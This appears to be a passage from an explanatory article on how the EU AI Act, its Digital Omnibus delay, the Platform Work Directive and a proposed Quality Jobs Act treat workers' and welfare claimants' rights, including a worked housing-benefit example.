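| AI for hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring | High-risk | High-risk, along with AI for other decisions on the terms of work |
| AI that allocates tasks | High-risk | High-risk only if it relies on workers' behaviour or personal traits |
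| AI that decides on public benefits | High-risk | High-risk for "essential" benefits and services, including healthcare |
| Social scoring | Banned for public authorities | Banned for everyone |
| Emotion recognition at work | Allowed with notice | Banned except for medical or safety reasons |
| Informing workers | No specific duty | Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI |
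| Stronger national labour law | No specific clause | Countries may keep or introduce it |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No duty | Duty for public bodies and some private ones |
| Explanation of a decision | No right | Right for people significantly affected by most high-risk systems |

The clause on national labour law matters because the AI Act is mainly a single-market law, and such laws can stop national governments from adding requirements. Without the clause, a software company might have argued that the Act overrode a national rule letting works councils negotiate over monitoring. The clause also protects collective agreements, but it doesn't oblige any country to strengthen its labour law.

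The duty to inform workers is weaker than the one Parliament wanted. Parliament's June 2023 negotiating position would have required employers to consult workers' representatives with a view to reaching an agreement. The adopted Act only requires employers to inform them. An employer could meet this duty by telling a union on Friday that new software will set targets from Monday, and the Act gives the union no right to bargain over the targets.

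The change on task allocation also reduced workers' protection. Software that sends each delivery to the nearest courier is probably no longer high-risk, while software that gives the best shifts to couriers with the highest ratings still is. The first kind can affect the pace of work as much as the second.

The impact assessment does little for workers in private companies. It applies only to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so a private warehouse that monitors its packers does not have to carry one out.

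### Human Rights Watch's criticism

In November 2021 the campaign group Human Rights Watch published a critique of the proposal that focused on the social safety net. The group argued that the proposal would not protect people from flawed systems that wrongly deprived them of benefits. It also said the proposal left too much of the checking to the companies that build the systems, banned social scoring too narrowly, and did not require human rights impact assessments.

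The amendments met part of this criticism. Legislators added the impact assessment and extended the ban on social scoring. The ban covers rating people by their social behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from data with no apparent connection to fraud. Fraud detection based on relevant data remains legal.

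Other weaknesses remained in the final AI Act. Companies that supply benefit software still assess their own compliance, usually without an outside inspector. A public body must send the results of its impact assessment to a supervisory authority, but it doesn't need the authority's approval before using the system.

The legislators also added an exemption that was not in the proposal. A supplier may decide that its system isn't high-risk after all if the system only performs, say, a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. In 2025 the Commission proposed that suppliers using the exemption should no longer have to register their systems in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the governments rejected this and agreed on simpler registration instead.

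### A benefit claim under the Act

Suppose a city buys machine-learning software to decide who qualifies for a housing benefit. The AI Act treats this software as high-risk, so its supplier must manage the risks, check the training data for errors and bias, document how the system works, and make it accurate enough for its purpose. The supplier must also design it to keep records and to let a person oversee it.

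The city has duties of its own:

- follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs
- assign trained staff to oversee it
- assess its likely effects on fundamental rights before first using it
- register its use in the EU database
- tell applicants that the system is helping to decide their claims
- explain the system's role, and the main reasons for the decision, to an applicant who asks after an adverse decision

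An applicant who suspects a breach can also complain to the supervisory authority.

These safeguards can be worth a lot of money to claimants. If the software wrongly refused 2% of 10,000 eligible applicants, 200 people would lose a total of €60,000 a month, and good oversight could recover that money.

None of the duties concerns whether €300 is enough. If the cheapest flat in the city costs €900 a month, eligible applicants will still be €600 short even if the software approves all of them on the day they apply. The impact assessment doesn't address this shortfall, because it covers harm from using the system, not the benefit rules the system applies. The city could also lower the income limit and exclude half the applicants without breaching these duties, as long as the software applied the new limit correctly.

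The duties also apply only to AI software. A program that only applies rules written by people, such as a fixed income limit, would probably fall outside the Act's definition, even if it made the same decisions about the same households.

### The delay

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to cover high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027. The Commission proposed the regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment, education and access to essential services, the areas closest to social rights.

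The delay happened mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. The bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work have applied since February 2025, and data protection law still applies.

Benefit claimants may have to wait longer for the Act's protections. The 2024 Act already set a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities and in use before the main duties began, though Cooley lists the date as new. A city that installs its benefit software in early 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, more than ten years after the White Paper, unless the software's design changes significantly in the meantime.

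The Omnibus also stopped most high-risk duties from applying directly to machinery. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) of ETUC give the example of a forklift truck with AI-controlled emergency braking. If the system fails to recognise a person, the driver and the safety representative need records that show why. The legislators wanted to avoid regulating the same machine twice, and machinery safety law still covers the forklift. But the Commission has until August 2028 to add the AI requirements to that law, and Ståhl and Romani worry that it will transfer only some of them.

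### Discrimination as a risk to manage

Niklas and Dencik returned to EU AI policy in *Data justice in the "twin objective" of market and risk*, a 2024 article in the journal Policy & Internet. They found that discrimination had moved into the mainstream of the policy, but as a risk to be managed while the EU built a market for AI. (The "twin objective" is the White Paper's phrase for promoting AI while addressing its risks.)

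The AI Act requires suppliers to look for biases in their data and, under strict conditions, lets them process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct those biases. These checks could reveal, for example, that software used to assess housing benefit applications rejects eligible migrants more often than other eligible applicants. They would not help if the law itself excluded most migrants from the benefit. In his LSE blog post, Niklas called for research on discrimination that goes beyond bias to people's needs, material equality and the state's distributional policies.

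In 2021, Niklas and Dencik criticised the debate for marginalising social rights, but the 2024 finding on discrimination suggests that wider recognition might not have changed much. The Act's recitals do mention the right to social protection, yet the duties attached to benefit systems are the same kind of checks on data, documents and oversight that apply to other high-risk AI.

### Stronger rules for platform work

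The EU went furthest on social rights in the Platform Work Directive, which the Commission proposed in December 2021 and the EU adopted in October 2024. It covers people who get work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), about 43 million people in the EU do so, and many earn less than the minimum wage, have no sick pay, and can lose their income overnight if an app deactivates their account.

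Some of the directive's rules resemble those in the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. But the directive also bars platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and from using automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers. Only a human may decide to close a worker's account.

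Workers' representatives also have a right to help from an expert of their choice when a platform introduces or substantially changes such systems. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for the expert. IndustriAll Europe had asked for something similar for works councils.

The Platform Work Directive's most important rule for social rights is that if the facts suggest a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. A courier who gains this status can claim the minimum wage, paid holidays and sick pay wherever national law gives them to employees. The directive doesn't set the level of these benefits, but it affects who receives them, so in practice the presumption is a distributive measure and comes closer to redistribution than anything in the AI Act.

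Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws. About half of the other 24 countries were still debating theirs.

### The Quality Jobs Act and other workers

A warehouse employee whose targets are set by an algorithm has much less protection than a courier whose deliveries are assigned by one. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the directive covers only platforms, while the AI Act doesn't cover software outside its definition of AI. Data protection law applies to both workplaces but, as with Tesco's armbands, an employer can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets. The gap affects many workplaces. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey in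 which 42% of small and medium-sized companies and mid-caps in the EU said they used AI or algorithmic management.

In December 2025, Parliament adopted a resolution calling on the Commission to propose a law to fill the gap, since Parliament can't propose legislation itself. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service, describes the requested law as a directive on transparency, human oversight, data protection and consulting workers, which would also protect their autonomy, mental health and work-life balance. According to datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, the resolution uses the Platform Work Directive's definition of algorithmic management. That definition covers monitoring and decision-making software whether or not it counts as AI.

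Parliament's employment committee backed the proposal by 41 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI* reports that members didn't want an algorithm alone to decide whom a company hires or fires. IndustriAll's 2019 warning applies here, since a manager who always follows the software's advice would satisfy such a rule without protecting anyone.

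Employers are less keen on new legislation. Pape reports that BusinessEurope, which represents them in Brussels, considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine talks between employers and unions. The objection has some merit for small firms, which would have to work out how another law fits with the AI Act and data protection rules.

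Limited evidence suggests that consulting workers need not make firms less productive. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains from the technology. But the sample is small and Germany has a long tradition of works councils, so the results may not hold elsewhere in Europe.

The Commission plans to respond with a Quality Jobs Act. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) listed five areas for action:

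- algorithmic management and AI at work
- health and safety
- subcontracting
- fair digital and green transitions
- enforcement and the role of employers and unions

On the first, it wanted automated decisions to be more transparent and "human-centred", and employees to be protected from excessive monitoring. It described the initiative as part of a strategy for competitiveness and prosperity, which means much of the justification is still about the market.

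ETUC welcomed the choice of subjects but, in a statement published by industriAll Europe, complained that the Commission often listed non-legislative action as an option. It called for binding law. Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to guarantee collective bargaining over the introduction and design of workplace algorithms. This would restore and go beyond Parliament's consultation duty, which was dropped from the AI Act.

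Roxana Mînzatu, an executive vice-president of the Commission, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal for the Act in early December 2026. The proposal had still not appeared on 1 December, when the European Federation of Building and Woodworkers and two other union federations rallied 800 workers outside the Commission's headquarters to press for strict rules on subcontracting. After the Commission publishes the proposal, Parliament and the governments must still agree on a text before it becomes law.

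### No equivalent for welfare

None of the five areas in the Quality Jobs Act covers the level of benefits or how agencies use software to administer them. The main EU rules on AI in welfare are still those in the AI Act and data protection law. In January 2023, national governments adopted a recommendation on adequate minimum income, which deals directly with whether benefits are enough to live on. However, it isn't binding and wasn't a response to AI.

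The limits on the EU's powers over social security explain much of this difference. Workers also have a formal role in making EU social policy that claimants lack. The EU treaties require the Commission to consult employers and unions before it proposes a social policy law, and 12 trade union and 22 employer organisations responded to the first consultation on the Quality Jobs Act. Employers and unions can also negotiate their own agreement and ask the EU to make it binding, which organisations of benefit claimants cannot do. Charities can write to the Commission, but Social Platform, a network of social NGOs, complained in its *Reaction to the Quality Jobs Roadmap* that the plan preceding the Act gave civil society too little recognition.
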